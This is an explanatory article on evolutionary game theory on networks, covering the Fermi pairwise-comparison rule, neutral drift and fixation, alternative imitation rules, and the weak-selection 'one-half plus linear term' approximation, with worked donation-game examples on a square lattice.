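# Pairwise-comparison updating in evolutionary games on networks: the Fermi rule, weak selection and the one-half approximation

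## What is being modelled when players on a network copy their neighbours?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the idea into biology in the 1970s. In their version, animals inherit their strategies, and animals that earn higher payoffs in encounters with others have more offspring. Traulsen and Hauert's review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2009) also describes a cultural interpretation, in which people copy the behaviour of someone they see doing well. Nobody has to be born or die, and people need not analyse or even understand the game.

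Pairwise-comparison updating is a family of rules for this second kind of spread. A focal player compares its payoff with that of one other player, the model player, and then either copies the model player's strategy or keeps its own. On a network, the model player is always a neighbour of the focal player. The network might represent friendships or adjoining farms, and the strategy might be anything one person can pick up from another.

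### The game

The simplest games have two strategies, A and B, and four payoffs. Write a_AB for what an A-player receives when it meets a B-player, and likewise a_AA, a_BA and a_BB, with the receiver's strategy always first. The running example here is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c so that its partner receives a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1 the table is:

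| Payoff to the player on the left | against a cooperator (A) | against a defector (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator (A) | a_AA = b − c = 2 | a_AB = −c = −1 |
| Defector (B) | a_BA = b = 3 | a_BB = 0 |

Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, so players do better among cooperators. Yet a player always earns 1 more by defecting, getting 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both are worse off when both defect. In the donation game, the gain from defecting is exactly c whatever the partner does. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, call this property equal gains from switching. Most two-strategy games lack it, so results for the donation game do not automatically carry over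 to them.

### A population in which anyone can meet anyone

The classical theory starts from a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to interact with everyone else. Let x be the share of A-players. An A-player then meets another A-player a fraction x of the time, and the average payoffs of the two strategies are

π_A = a_AA x + a_AB (1 − x) and π_B = a_BA x + a_BB (1 − x).

The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, gives the rate at which x changes:

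dx/dt = x (π_A − π̄), where π̄ = x π_A + (1 − x) π_B is the average payoff in the whole population.

The term in brackets is the payoff advantage of A over the average. A spreads if this term is positive and declines if it is negative, and the term's size sets the speed. The factor x in front makes growth proportional to the number of A-players, since only they can produce A-offspring or be imitated as A-players, so a strategy that dies out never comes back.

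Substituting the average payoff turns the equation into dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B), which is easier to read as a model of copying. The product x(1 − x) is the chance that a randomly chosen focal player uses B while a randomly chosen model player uses A. Copying changes the focal player's strategy only when the two players differ, so for a given payoff difference, change is fastest at x = 1/2 and falls to zero as x approaches 0 or 1.

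For the donation game π_A = bx − c and π_B = bx. The benefit cancels and leaves

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

In a well-mixed population, cooperators decline from any mixed starting point, however large b is, because only they incur c, while cooperators and defectors receive the benefit equally. With c = 1 and half the population cooperating at the start, the share of cooperators falls to 27% after one unit of time and to under 1% after five. The average payoff, (b − c)x, falls with it.

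If each strategy is the best reply to itself, whichever starts out common enough takes over. If each is the best reply to the other, the population settles at a mixture in which the fraction playing A is x = (a_BB − a_AB)/(a_AA − a_AB − a_BA + a_BB).

*The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) describes the replicator equation as the deterministic limit of an infinitely large, well-mixed population. The equation therefore leaves out randomness, which averages out in so large a population, and spatial structure. Models of copying on networks include both.

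### A population on a network

In a network model, each player occupies a node and plays the game only with its neighbours, the players it is linked to. On a regular graph of degree k, every player has exactly k neighbours. A ring has k = 2, and a square lattice, where each player's neighbours are those above, below, left and right, has k = 4. Simulations usually join opposite edges of the lattice so that no player sits on a border. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), for example, uses such a lattice with 200 players to a side, or 40,000 in total. A well-mixed population corresponds to the complete graph, in which every player is linked to every other.

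The network matters because strategies spread only between neighbours, so players with the same strategy end up next to each other more often than if the strategies were arranged at random. A cooperator in a cluster of cooperators collects benefits that, in a well-mixed population, it would have to share with every defector.

A player with several neighbours plays several games, and the modeller must combine the results into one number. The accumulated payoff is their sum. On a graph of degree k, a cooperator with i cooperating neighbours accumulates bi − ck, because it receives b from each of the i and loses c in each of its k games. A defector with j cooperating neighbours accumulates bj. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) gives these formulas. The averaged payoff is the accumulated payoff divided by the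 number of neighbours.

Takiguchi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation*, add up a player's payoffs, while *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026) averages them over the k neighbours. Maciejewski and colleagues point out that the choice is harmless on a regular graph, because averaging divides every player's payoff by the same factor k. This only rescales the selection intensity β, which sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. With four neighbours, β = 0.1 on accumulated payoffs produces the same dynamics as β = 0.4 on averaged ones. Readers comparing β between papers therefore need to check which convention each one follows.

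On an irregular network, accumulating payoffs and averaging them give different models. If a defector earns 3 from each cooperating neighbour, a defector whose ten neighbours all cooperate accumulates 30, ten times as much as a defector whose only neighbour cooperates, but both average 3. According to Maciejewski and colleagues, everyone plays the same game when payoffs are accumulated, though some play it more often than others, whereas with averaged payoffs players in different positions are in effect playing different games. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) argues for accumulating because people with many contacts have somehow managed to make and keep them, perhaps through better social skills, and a model should let that count.

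### One step of pairwise comparison

These models update one player at a time. At each step, the computer picks a focal player at random from the whole population, then picks one of that player's neighbours at random as the model player. It calculates the payoff difference Δ, which is the model player's payoff minus the focal player's. The focal player then copies the model player's strategy with a probability that depends on Δ, and otherwise keeps its own. If the two players already share a strategy, copying changes nothing. Some models add mutation. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, for example, the focal player occasionally switches to a random strategy instead of looking at a neighbour.

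Suppose a focal player, F, is updating its strategy on a square lattice with b = 3 and c = 1. F defects, as do its neighbours to the north, west and south. Its neighbour to the east, M, cooperates, as do M's three neighbours other than F. M is drawn at random as the model player.

F receives 3 from M and nothing from its other neighbours, and pays nothing, so its payoff is 3. M receives 3 from each of three cooperators and pays 1 for each of its four neighbours, including F, which gives 9 − 4 = 5. So Δ = 5 − 3 = 2, or 0.5 with averaged payoffs. The comparison favours copying M, even though the defector gains 3 and the cooperator loses 1 on the link between them. M makes up the difference on its other three links, where it earns 2 each.

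If F's northern neighbour were also a cooperator, F would earn 6, Δ would be −1, and the comparison would instead favour F keeping its strategy. F might still copy M, because in most versions of the rule players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less, and Δ only changes the probability of copying.

Suppose that in the original arrangement F does copy M. F is now a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour, so it receives 3 and loses 4. By imitating a player whose payoff was 5, F has lowered its own payoff from 3 to −1. M's payoff rises from 5 to 8, and F's three defecting neighbours gain 3 each. M's success came mostly from its neighbours, and F copied only M's strategy. Imitation therefore differs from optimisation. A player who worked out the best reply to its neighbours would never cooperate in this game, on any network, since with four neighbours switching to cooperation always lowers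 its payoff by 4.

### Neutral drift and fixation

When β is zero, payoffs have no effect, and the focal player copies the model player with probability one half. This is neutral drift. Apart from its speed, it is identical to the voter model from physics, in which a randomly selected individual adopts the opinion of a random neighbour.

On a regular graph, neutral drift favours neither strategy. For any link between an A-player and a B-player, the random draw is equally likely to make either one the focal player and the other its model, so gaining an A-player is as likely as losing one. The expected number of A-players therefore stays constant, but the actual number fluctuates until it reaches either zero or the population size N. It then stops changing, because no one has a different strategy to copy. A strategy that has taken over the whole population has reached fixation.

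The chance that a single newcomer's strategy gets that far follows from the same balance. Start with one A-player among N. The expected number of A-players is 1 at the start and must still be 1 at the end. But at the end the actual number is either N, with some probability ρ, or zero. So Nρ = 1, and

ρ = 1/N.

A single neutral newcomer in a population of 100 has a 1% chance of taking over. Traulsen and Hauert solve for the chance of fixation from every possible number of A-players in a well-mixed population of size N, and find that j neutral newcomers take over with probability j/N. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mixed updating in structured populations* that on a regular graph a single neutral newcomer has a 1/N chance of taking over wherever it starts.

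On an irregular network, a strategy's chance of taking over depends on where it starts, because well-connected players are copied more often. In a row of three players, the middle player's strategy takes over with probability 1/2 and each end player's with probability 1/4. The average over the three positions is still 1/3, and the average is 1/N on every network of N players.

In finite populations, selection is judged against this neutral value. Ohtsuki and colleagues count selection as favouring cooperation when a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, reaches fixation with probability greater than 1/N. They estimate that probability from a million simulation runs for each setting, which is about as many as they need when the neutral value is 1% or, with 500 players, 0.2%. The replicator equation has no neutral fixation, because when the two strategies earn the same, dx/dt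 is zero and the population keeps its starting mixture forever. Takiguchi and Hasegawa note that the voter model also keeps its starting mixture on an infinitely large network, where the fluctuations that would bring it to consensus vanish.

The payoff table and the network do not determine the outcome on their own, so modellers must also specify the copying rule. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that, for the same game on the same graph, selection can favour cooperators under one rule but never does under another that differs only in who competes with whom. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a "huge variety" of such rules. Within pairwise comparison, modellers must still choose how the probability of copying depends on Δ, and the most common choice is a logistic function.

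## Why is the chance of copying a logistic function of the payoff difference?

Under the Fermi rule, a focal player copies the model player with probability

p(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the model player's payoff minus the focal player's, and the selection intensity β is zero or positive. Plotted against Δ, this is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. It is close to 0 when the model player earns much less, passes through one half when the two earn the same, and approaches 1 when the model player earns much more.

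In the lattice example, the defector F earned 3 and its cooperating neighbour M earned 5, so Δ was 2. Giving F a second cooperating neighbour made Δ equal to −1. F's chance of copying M, once the draw has picked M as the model player, is:

| Selection intensity | Δ = −1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 0.1 | 47.5% | 50% | 55.0% |
| β = 1 | 26.9% | 50% | 88.1% |
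| β = 10 | 0.005% | 50% | over 99.99% |

An extra unit of payoff changes the chance of copying most when the two players have nearly equal payoffs, because the curve is steepest at Δ = 0, where its slope is β/4, and flattens on both sides. With β = 1, the first unit of payoff advantage raises the chance of copying from 50% to 73%, while the fifth raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

When β = 0, exp(−βΔ) equals 1 whatever the payoffs, so players copy with probability one half and the result is neutral drift. As β grows, exp(−βΔ) shrinks towards zero for any positive Δ and grows without bound for any negative Δ. In the limit of infinite β, players always copy a neighbour who earns more and never copy one who earns less, however small the difference. If the payoffs are equal, the probability of copying is still one half, and chance still decides which players meet.

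Only the product βΔ enters the formula, so whether selection is weak or strong depends on the size of the payoff differences as well as on β. With β = 0.1, a payoff difference of 2 raises the chance of copying from 0.5 to only about 0.55, but a difference of 100 raises it to more than 0.9999.

### Odds, fitness and the units of payoff

The odds of copying are the chance of copying divided by the chance of not copying. Since 1 − p(Δ) = exp(−βΔ)/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), the odds are

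p(Δ)/(1 − p(Δ)) = exp(βΔ).

Each extra unit of payoff difference multiplies the odds of copying by exp(β). With β = 1, the odds are about 7.4 to 1 at Δ = 2 and about 20 to 1 at Δ = 3. The logarithm of the odds, which statisticians call the logit, is βΔ.

The same rule can describe a contest between two fitnesses. Suppose a player with payoff π has fitness F = exp(βπ). Multiplying the top and bottom of the Fermi formula by the model player's fitness gives

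p = F_model/(F_focal + F_model).

In *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, Hauert and McAvoy (2024) start from this ratio, which they describe as a biased coin toss, and obtain the Fermi rule by making fitness an exponential function of payoff. With β = 0.1, F's payoff of 3 gives a fitness of 1.350 and M's payoff of 5 gives 1.649. M's share of the total fitness is 55.0%, as in the table.

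One reason for choosing exponential fitness is that it stays positive at any strength of selection. Many models instead use the fitness 1 − w + wπ, where w sets the strength of selection. In the lattice example, a cooperator with four defecting neighbours earns −4, so this fitness is 1 − 5w, which is positive only if w is below 0.2.

Adding the same amount to every player's payoff leaves Δ, and therefore p, unchanged. In fitness terms, the addition multiplies both fitnesses by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. If fitness were 1 + βπ, the addition would not cancel. With β = 0.1, F's chance of copying M would then be 53.6%, and adding 10 to both payoffs would lower it to 52.1%. Multiplying every payoff by the same number, as averaging does on a regular graph, only rescales β. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) draws the same contrast on regular networks,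 where rescaling the payoffs changes the dynamics under the Fermi rule, whereas adding a constant changes them under the Moran rule, in which players copy neighbours in proportion to fitness.

On an irregular network with accumulated payoffs, adding a constant to every entry in the payoff table changes the chance of copying between players with different numbers of neighbours. If the constant is 1, a player with ten neighbours gains 10 and a player with one neighbour gains 1, so Δ between them shifts by 9.

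Payoffs that everyone shares also cancel. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, study a public goods game in a well-mixed population. Each of N players either contributes to a common pool or does not, and the pool is multiplied by r and divided equally among all N. Because everyone receives the same share, the payoff difference between a contributor and a non-contributor is just the contribution, and r has no effect on copying. When r is larger than N, each unit contributed returns more than one unit to the contributor, so everyone would gain by contributing. The Fermi rule still favours non-contributors, because they earn more than contributors at the moment of comparison. Foster and colleagues prove that, under this rule with mutation that favours neither strategy, cooperators make up at most half the population on average whenever every defector earns more than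 every cooperator.

### Two identities

Two properties of the formula carry much of the later mathematics. Replacing Δ by −Δ and then multiplying top and bottom by exp(−βΔ) gives

p(−Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)) = exp(−βΔ)/(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

This has the same denominator as p(Δ), so adding the two gives

p(Δ) + p(−Δ) = 1.

When an A-player and a B-player are linked on a regular graph, each is equally likely to be the focal player. If the A-player earns Δ more, the B-player copies with probability p(Δ) when it is focal, and the A-player copies with probability p(−Δ) when it is focal. The chance that one of them switches is therefore ½p(Δ) + ½p(−Δ) = ½, whatever the payoffs, so selection affects only which strategy is copied.

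Subtracting instead of adding gives (1 − exp(−βΔ))/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). Multiplying top and bottom by exp(βΔ/2) turns this into

p(Δ) − p(−Δ) = (exp(βΔ/2) − exp(−βΔ/2))/(exp(βΔ/2) + exp(−βΔ/2)) = tanh(βΔ/2).

Under the Fermi rule, the probability p(Δ) that the player with the lower payoff copies the other and the probability p(−Δ) of the reverse sum to 1. Their difference, p(Δ) − p(−Δ) = tanh(βΔ/2), measures the net advantage of the strategy with the higher payoff. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 2, the difference is about 0.10, since the player with the lower payoff copies the other 55% of the time and the reverse happens 45% of the time. Averaging the equations for the sum and the difference gives p(Δ) = ½[1 + tanh(βΔ/2)], another common way to write the Fermi rule.

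### From choosing to copying

Economists used the logistic function to model how a player chooses among its own options before the function became a rule for copying others. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, modelled players on a lattice who occasionally reconsider their strategies. In his model, the log-odds that a player chooses one option over another are proportional to the difference between the two options' payoffs, given what its neighbours are doing. Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, calls this the log-linear process, and others call it the logit rule.

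The two rules use the same formula but can give very different probabilities. Cooperating would lower F's payoff by 4, so under the logit rule with β = 1, F has a 1.8% chance of cooperating each time it reconsiders. Under the Fermi rule, F has a one-in-four chance of drawing M as its model player and then an 88% chance of copying it, which gives a 22% chance of cooperating.

In the donation game on a regular graph of degree k, switching to cooperation lowers a player's payoff by ck whatever its neighbours do. Under the logit rule, each player therefore cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(βck)), and clusters of cooperators offer no advantage. On the lattice with c = 1 and β = 1, the long-run share of cooperators is 1.8%, however large b is. Cooperation cannot die out permanently, as it can under copying, because a player surrounded by defectors can still choose to cooperate. *Role-separating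 ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration* (2017) calls the logit rule "innovative" for this reason, and notes that its results are very different from those of imitation.

The copying version on a lattice came from physicists. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, modified earlier models by Martin Nowak, Robert May and others. In the original Nowak–May model, each player adopts the strategy of whoever earned most among itself and its neighbours. Szabó and Tőke's players look at one randomly chosen neighbour and copy it with probability

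1/(1 + exp(−Δ/K)),

which is the Fermi rule with K = 1/β. They introduced K as noise that permits "irrational choices", meaning copying a neighbour who earns less. K has the same units as payoff and sets the size of the mistakes players tend to make. A player copies a neighbour who earns K less 27% of the time, but one who earns 5K less only 0.7% of the time.

Szabó and Tőke chose pairwise comparison partly because it suited cluster methods, which approximate a lattice by the frequencies of small patterns of neighbouring players. Pair approximation is the simplest of these methods, but they went up to patterns of six players, which meant solving for 20 unknowns. Pairwise comparison keeps such calculations manageable because it involves fewer players. On a square lattice, the payoffs of two neighbours depend on the strategies of eight players, while those of a player and all four neighbours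 depend on thirteen.

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) named the pairwise comparison process in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. They applied the rule, previously used on lattices, to finite well-mixed populations and took the Fermi function from earlier work, citing Blume as well as Szabó and Tőke. They wanted a single model to cover every intensity of selection, from random drift at β = 0 to strict imitation of the player with the higher payoff as β grows. They treated β as an inverse temperature, so payoffs have little influence in a "hot" population.

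### How far the physics goes

In physics, the Fermi–Dirac distribution gives the probability that a particle such as an electron occupies a state of a given energy, as a logistic function of energy divided by temperature. The Fermi rule uses only the formula, not the physics, since many players can share a strategy but two electrons cannot occupy the same state.

The connection with Roy Glauber's work is closer. In 1963 Glauber added dynamics to the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a lattice of spins that each point up or down. At each step, a randomly chosen spin flips with probability 1/(1 + exp(ΔE/K)), where ΔE is the resulting change in the magnet's energy and K is the temperature. Flips that lower the energy are more likely, but at high temperatures the change in energy has little effect on the probability. Replacing the fall in energy with a gain in payoff gives the logit rule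 for two strategies.

At equilibrium, each arrangement of spins in Glauber's model occurs with a probability proportional to exp(−E/K), the Boltzmann distribution. *Evolutionary games on graphs* shows that the same result holds for the logit rule if the game has a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player switches. For the donation game on a regular graph, this function is −ck times the number of cooperators. Under the Boltzmann distribution, each player therefore cooperates independently with the probability found above.

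This correspondence fails when players copy each other. The Fermi rule compares the payoffs of two players in different neighbourhoods, while Glauber's model compares the energy of the same magnet before and after a flip. When F copies M, Δ is 2 but F's own payoff falls by 4. The Boltzmann result also relies on detailed balance, meaning that in equilibrium every change happens as often as its reverse. Under pure copying, a population can become all defectors but can never leave that state. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* accordingly classes these models as non-equilibrium systems with no Hamiltonian (energy function).

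β is an inverse temperature only in the sense that 1/β measures noise. The equilibrium formula does not apply, so researchers have to calculate step by step how a population changes, or simulate it. Methods from statistical physics, such as cluster approximations, are still useful.

### Other ways to turn a payoff difference into a probability

The most direct alternative is a straight line. Under the linear rule, the focal player copies with probability

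1/2 + (w/2)(Δ/Δmax),

where Δmax is the largest payoff difference that can occur and w, between 0 and 1, is the selection intensity. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, use the version with w = 1 and call it the local process. Dividing by Δmax keeps the probability between 0 and 1, but it also means that the modeller must know the most extreme payoffs in advance. On the lattice with b = 3 and c = 1, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 12 and a cooperator with four defecting neighbours earns −4, so Δmax is 16. M's advantage of 2 then raises the chance of copying only to 56.3%, even at the strongest selection the rule allows.

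Under proportional imitation, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* credits to the economist Karl Schlag, the focal player never copies a model player who earns less, and copies one who earns more with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, for example Δ/Δmax. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) cites a result that proportional rules perform best among imitation rules, for both the individual and the population. That result does not cover the Fermi rule, under which the chance of copying is not proportional to the payoff difference and players sometimes copy those who earn less.

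The linear rule with w = 1 and proportional imitation both give p(Δ) − p(−Δ) = Δ/Δmax, so both lead to the replicator equation in a large well-mixed population. The linear rule involves more chance. When two strategies earn the same payoff, players following it still copy each other half the time, which produces neutral drift, while players following proportional imitation don't copy each other.

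Strict imitation, often called "imitate if better", means copying whenever the model player earns more and never otherwise. It matches the Fermi rule at very large β except when payoffs tie, when the Fermi rule still copies with probability one-half. Ties can be common on a lattice. For example, if b = 4 and c = 1, a cooperator earns exactly as much as a defector that has one fewer cooperating neighbour.

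A further variant keeps the logistic curve but shifts it sideways:

p(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ + α)).

A positive α represents inertia, a preference for the player's current strategy. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) uses this form to describe laboratory data, along with a chance that players switch strategy spontaneously. With α = 1, a player copies an equally successful neighbour only 27% of the time. The sum p(Δ) + p(−Δ) is then less than 1, so neighbours with different strategies take longer to end up with the same one.

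For F and M, the rules give the following probabilities:

| Rule | Δ = −1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi, β = 0.1 | 47.5% | 50% | 55.0% |
| Fermi, β = 1 | 26.9% | 50% | 88.1% |
| Linear, w = 1 | 46.9% | 50% | 56.3% |
| Proportional imitation | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Strict imitation | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fermi with inertia, β = 1, α = 1 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 73.1% |

### What justifies the logistic choice

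The Fermi rule is popular largely because it is convenient. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) attributes its wide use to its analytical tractability. The curve is smooth, so it has a well-defined slope at Δ = 0, where strict imitation jumps and proportional imitation has a kink. The rule works for payoffs of any size without a Δmax. Varying a single parameter takes it from a coin toss to strict imitation.

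The logistic form also gives exact formulas for fixation. In a well-mixed population, the chance that a strategy takes over depends on the ratio, at each stage, between the probability of losing a player of that strategy and the probability of gaining one. Under the Fermi rule this ratio is p(−Δ)/p(Δ) = exp(−βΔ), so multiplying the ratios together, as the calculation requires, only means adding exponents. Traulsen and colleagues used this to derive a compact formula for the fixation probability at any intensity of selection and from any starting number of players. With the inertia constant, the ratio is no longer a single exponential, so the product can't be simplified this way.

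None of this is evidence about how people decide. *Evolutionary games on graphs* says that no general law of nature dictates such rules, and describes them as simplified summaries of deeper processes in the human mind. Random utility models, in which players see payoffs with some error and choose whatever looks best, come closest to a derivation. Blume notes that the log-linear rule belongs to this family.

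The argument carries over to copying. Suppose the focal player perceives Δ plus a random error and copies whenever the total is positive. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Fermi rule. A uniform distribution wide enough to cover every possible Δ gives the linear rule. A normal distribution with a suitable scale gives a curve within about one percentage point of the logistic one. The derivation therefore replaces an assumption about the shape of the curve with one about the distribution of the errors, and data on copying would rarely be precise enough to tell a logistic error from a normal one. It also doesn't explain why a player would want to copy a neighbour whose payoff depends on a different set of partners.

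For some questions the exact curve may not matter. *How Noise Matters* examines coordination games, in which each strategy is the best reply to itself, in a well-mixed population whose players choose among their own options. If the noise is symmetric, then as it shrinks the population settles on the strategy that pays more against an opponent equally likely to play either. Symmetry here amounts to p(Δ) + p(−Δ) = 1, which the linear rule and many other curves also satisfy. If the noise is not symmetric, the paper shows that there is some coordination game in which the population settles on the other strategy.

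Bladon and colleagues compared the linear and Fermi rules with two versions of the Moran process in a repeated game where the strategies are to always cooperate, always defect or reciprocate. In very large populations, raising the mutation rate produced the same sequence of outcomes under all four rules, but at different thresholds. In finite populations, cycles between cooperation and defection were faster under the Fermi rule than under the other rules.

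## Why does the rule become one half plus a linear term?

The Fermi rule puts payoffs inside an exponential, so the average payoff difference is not enough to predict how often a player switches strategy. Suppose half of a defector's comparisons are with neighbours who earn 6 more than it does, and half are with neighbours who earn 2 less. With β = 1, it copies the richer neighbours 99.8% of the time and the poorer ones 11.9%, which averages 55.8%. The average payoff difference is 2, yet a defector whose neighbours all earned 2 more would copy 88.1% of the time. The modeller therefore needs the whole distribution of payoffs, which on a network depends on how strategies are arranged around both players.

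If the copying probability were a straight line in Δ, the average payoff difference would be enough. The logistic curve is nearly straight around Δ = 0, so this almost holds when payoffs matter little. With β = 0.1, the same defector copies 54.8% of the time, and one whose neighbours all earned 2 more would copy 55.0% of the time. The one-half approximation replaces the curve with the line

p(Δ) ≈ 1/2 + βΔ/4.

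### The expansion

Write z for βΔ. For small z, the exponential exp(−z) is close to 1 − z, so

p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) ≈ 1/(2 − z) = ½ · 1/(1 − z/2) ≈ ½(1 + z/2) = 1/2 + z/4.

The last step uses the fact that 1/(1 − u) is close to 1 + u when u is small.

A Taylor series also shows what this leaves out. It rebuilds a function from its value and its derivatives at a single point, here z = 0:

p(z) = p(0) + p′(0)z + p″(0)z²/2 + p‴(0)z³/6 + …

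The derivatives of the logistic function are easy to find because they can all be written in terms of p itself.

- The value p(0) is 1/2, the chance of copying a player with the same payoff.
- The slope is p′ = p(1 − p), which at p = 1/2 equals 1/4.
- The second derivative is p″ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). The last factor is zero at p = 1/2, so there is no quadratic term.
- The third derivative at zero is −2 × (1/4)² = −1/8, and dividing by 6 gives −1/48.

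Putting these together, and adding the next term for good measure,

p = 1/2 + βΔ/4 − (βΔ)³/48 + (βΔ)⁵/480 − …

The quadratic term vanishes because p(Δ) + p(−Δ) = 1. If p is above one half at Δ, it must be below one half by the same amount at −Δ, but a squared term would add the same amount at both. The same argument removes every higher even power.

The linear approximation is above the Fermi function when Δ is positive and below it when Δ is negative, and the two never differ by more than |βΔ|³/48. This gap is about (βΔ)²/12 of the linear term, so the linear term is accurate to 1% as long as |βΔ| is at most about 0.35.

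| βΔ | Exact probability | 1/2 + βΔ/4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52498 | 0.525 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 0.6225 | 0.625 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.75 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1.25 | 0.297 |

At βΔ = 2, the linear approximation gives a copying probability of 1, although the focal player has a 12% chance of not copying. It gives values above 1 when βΔ is greater than 2 and below 0 when βΔ is less than −2, so it is no longer a probability there. Adding the cubic term helps at βΔ = 1, where the result is 0.729, but at βΔ = 3 the result is 0.69, which is nearly as far from the true value as the linear approximation. The series converges only for βΔ between −π and π, so adding more terms does not make the approximation accurate outside that range.

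### Which quantity has to be small

The expansion is in powers of βΔ, so the linear approximation can be inaccurate even for small β if the payoff differences are large. On the square lattice with b = 3 and c = 1, Δ can reach 16 when a cooperator compares itself with a defector. With β = 0.1, βΔ is then 1.6, and the approximation gives a 90% chance of copying, while the Fermi rule gives 83%. For the defector F and its cooperating neighbour M, whose payoffs differ by only 2, the two values at the same β are 55.00% and 54.98%.

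The large payoff differences on this lattice all favour defectors. A cooperator linked to a defector has at most three cooperating neighbours, so it earns at most 5, while that defector earns at least 3. The cooperator's lead is therefore at most 2, which is M's lead over F. The linear approximation overstates large advantages more than small ones, so using it when β is too big makes defectors look more successful than they would be under the Fermi rule.

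Adding payoffs over neighbours, rather than averaging them, makes Δ larger. In the donation game on a regular graph of degree k, the largest possible difference is k(b + c), between a defector who gains b from every neighbour and a cooperator who loses c to every neighbour. With 100 neighbours and b + c = 4, Δ can reach 400, so even β = 0.01 makes βΔ as large as 4. Averaged payoffs differ by at most b + c for any number of neighbours, so the same β gives at most 0.04. Modellers who add payoffs must therefore reduce β as k grows to keep βΔ small. Takiguchi and Hasegawa add payoffs over four neighbours with b = 2 and c = 1, and illustrate their method with β = 1/300. Δ is then at most 12 and βΔ at most 0.04, so the linear approximation is off by little more than one part in a million.

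On an irregular network where each player's payoffs are summed over its neighbours, the best-connected player limits how strong selection can be before the approximation fails. One defector with 100 cooperating neighbours is enough to make the approximation inaccurate in its own neighbourhood, even if it is accurate everywhere else.

The same choice arises in a well-mixed population, where everyone plays everyone. When Traulsen and colleagues introduced the pairwise comparison process, they added up each player's payoffs from all N − 1 partners. In one of their prisoner's dilemmas, with 20 players, a defector always earns 21 more than a cooperator. At β = 0.1, βΔ is then 2.1, already outside the range of the line. In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) average the payoffs instead. Averaging would cut the difference from 21 to about 1.1, and βΔ to 0.11.

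Group games increase Δ further. In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) have each player organise one game with its k neighbours and also join the games that those neighbours organise. A player on a square lattice therefore adds up payoffs from five games of five players each. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki justify small βΔ by arguing that many things besides the game affect whether a strategy spreads.

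Under the Fermi rule, only the difference between payoffs has to be small relative to 1/β for the linear approximation to hold. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) reaches the same expansion by writing the rule as the model's share of the two players' total fitness, where fitness is exp(βπ). If fitness is instead 1 + βπ, which approximates exp(βπ) for small βπ, the expansion still begins 1/2 + βΔ/4. But it then has a quadratic term, −β²(π_model² − π_focal²)/8, which depends on the payoffs themselves and not only on Δ. With linear fitness, therefore, βπ has to be small for each player.

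McAvoy and Hauert also simulated pairwise comparison on a random network of 500 players with three neighbours each. The payoffs came from a snowdrift game, in which two people stuck behind a snowdrift each prefer that the other shovels. Payoffs differed by at most 16.5 and β was 0.01, so βΔ stayed below 0.17. The average change in the number of cooperators deviated only slightly from a prediction based on the linear term.

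### What the half and the linear term each do

Suppose F and M have just come up for comparison in each of 1,000 copies of the lattice, with β = 0.1. F is the focal player in 500 cases and copies M in 275 of them. M is the focal player in the other 500 and copies F in 225. Cooperation gains 50 players on net. With β = 0, each count would be 250. The payoffs therefore shift 25 switches from one direction to the other, while the total stays at 500.

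In the linear approximation, a player copies a neighbour who earns Δ more with probability 1/2 + βΔ/4, and the neighbour copies the player with probability 1/2 − βΔ/4. The linear terms cancel in the sum, so only the halves determine how often one player copies the other. The difference between the two probabilities is βΔ/2, which is the first term in the expansion of the exact difference, tanh(βΔ/2).

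The same separation holds for a single step in a whole population. The chance that a particular player copies a particular neighbour in one step is 1/N for drawing the player, times 1/k for drawing the neighbour, times the copying probability. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) expands this product for an arbitrary network. On a regular graph, the result is 1/(2Nk) without selection, plus βΔ/(4Nk) from payoffs. On a lattice of 40,000 players with four neighbours each, the part without selection is 1/320,000.

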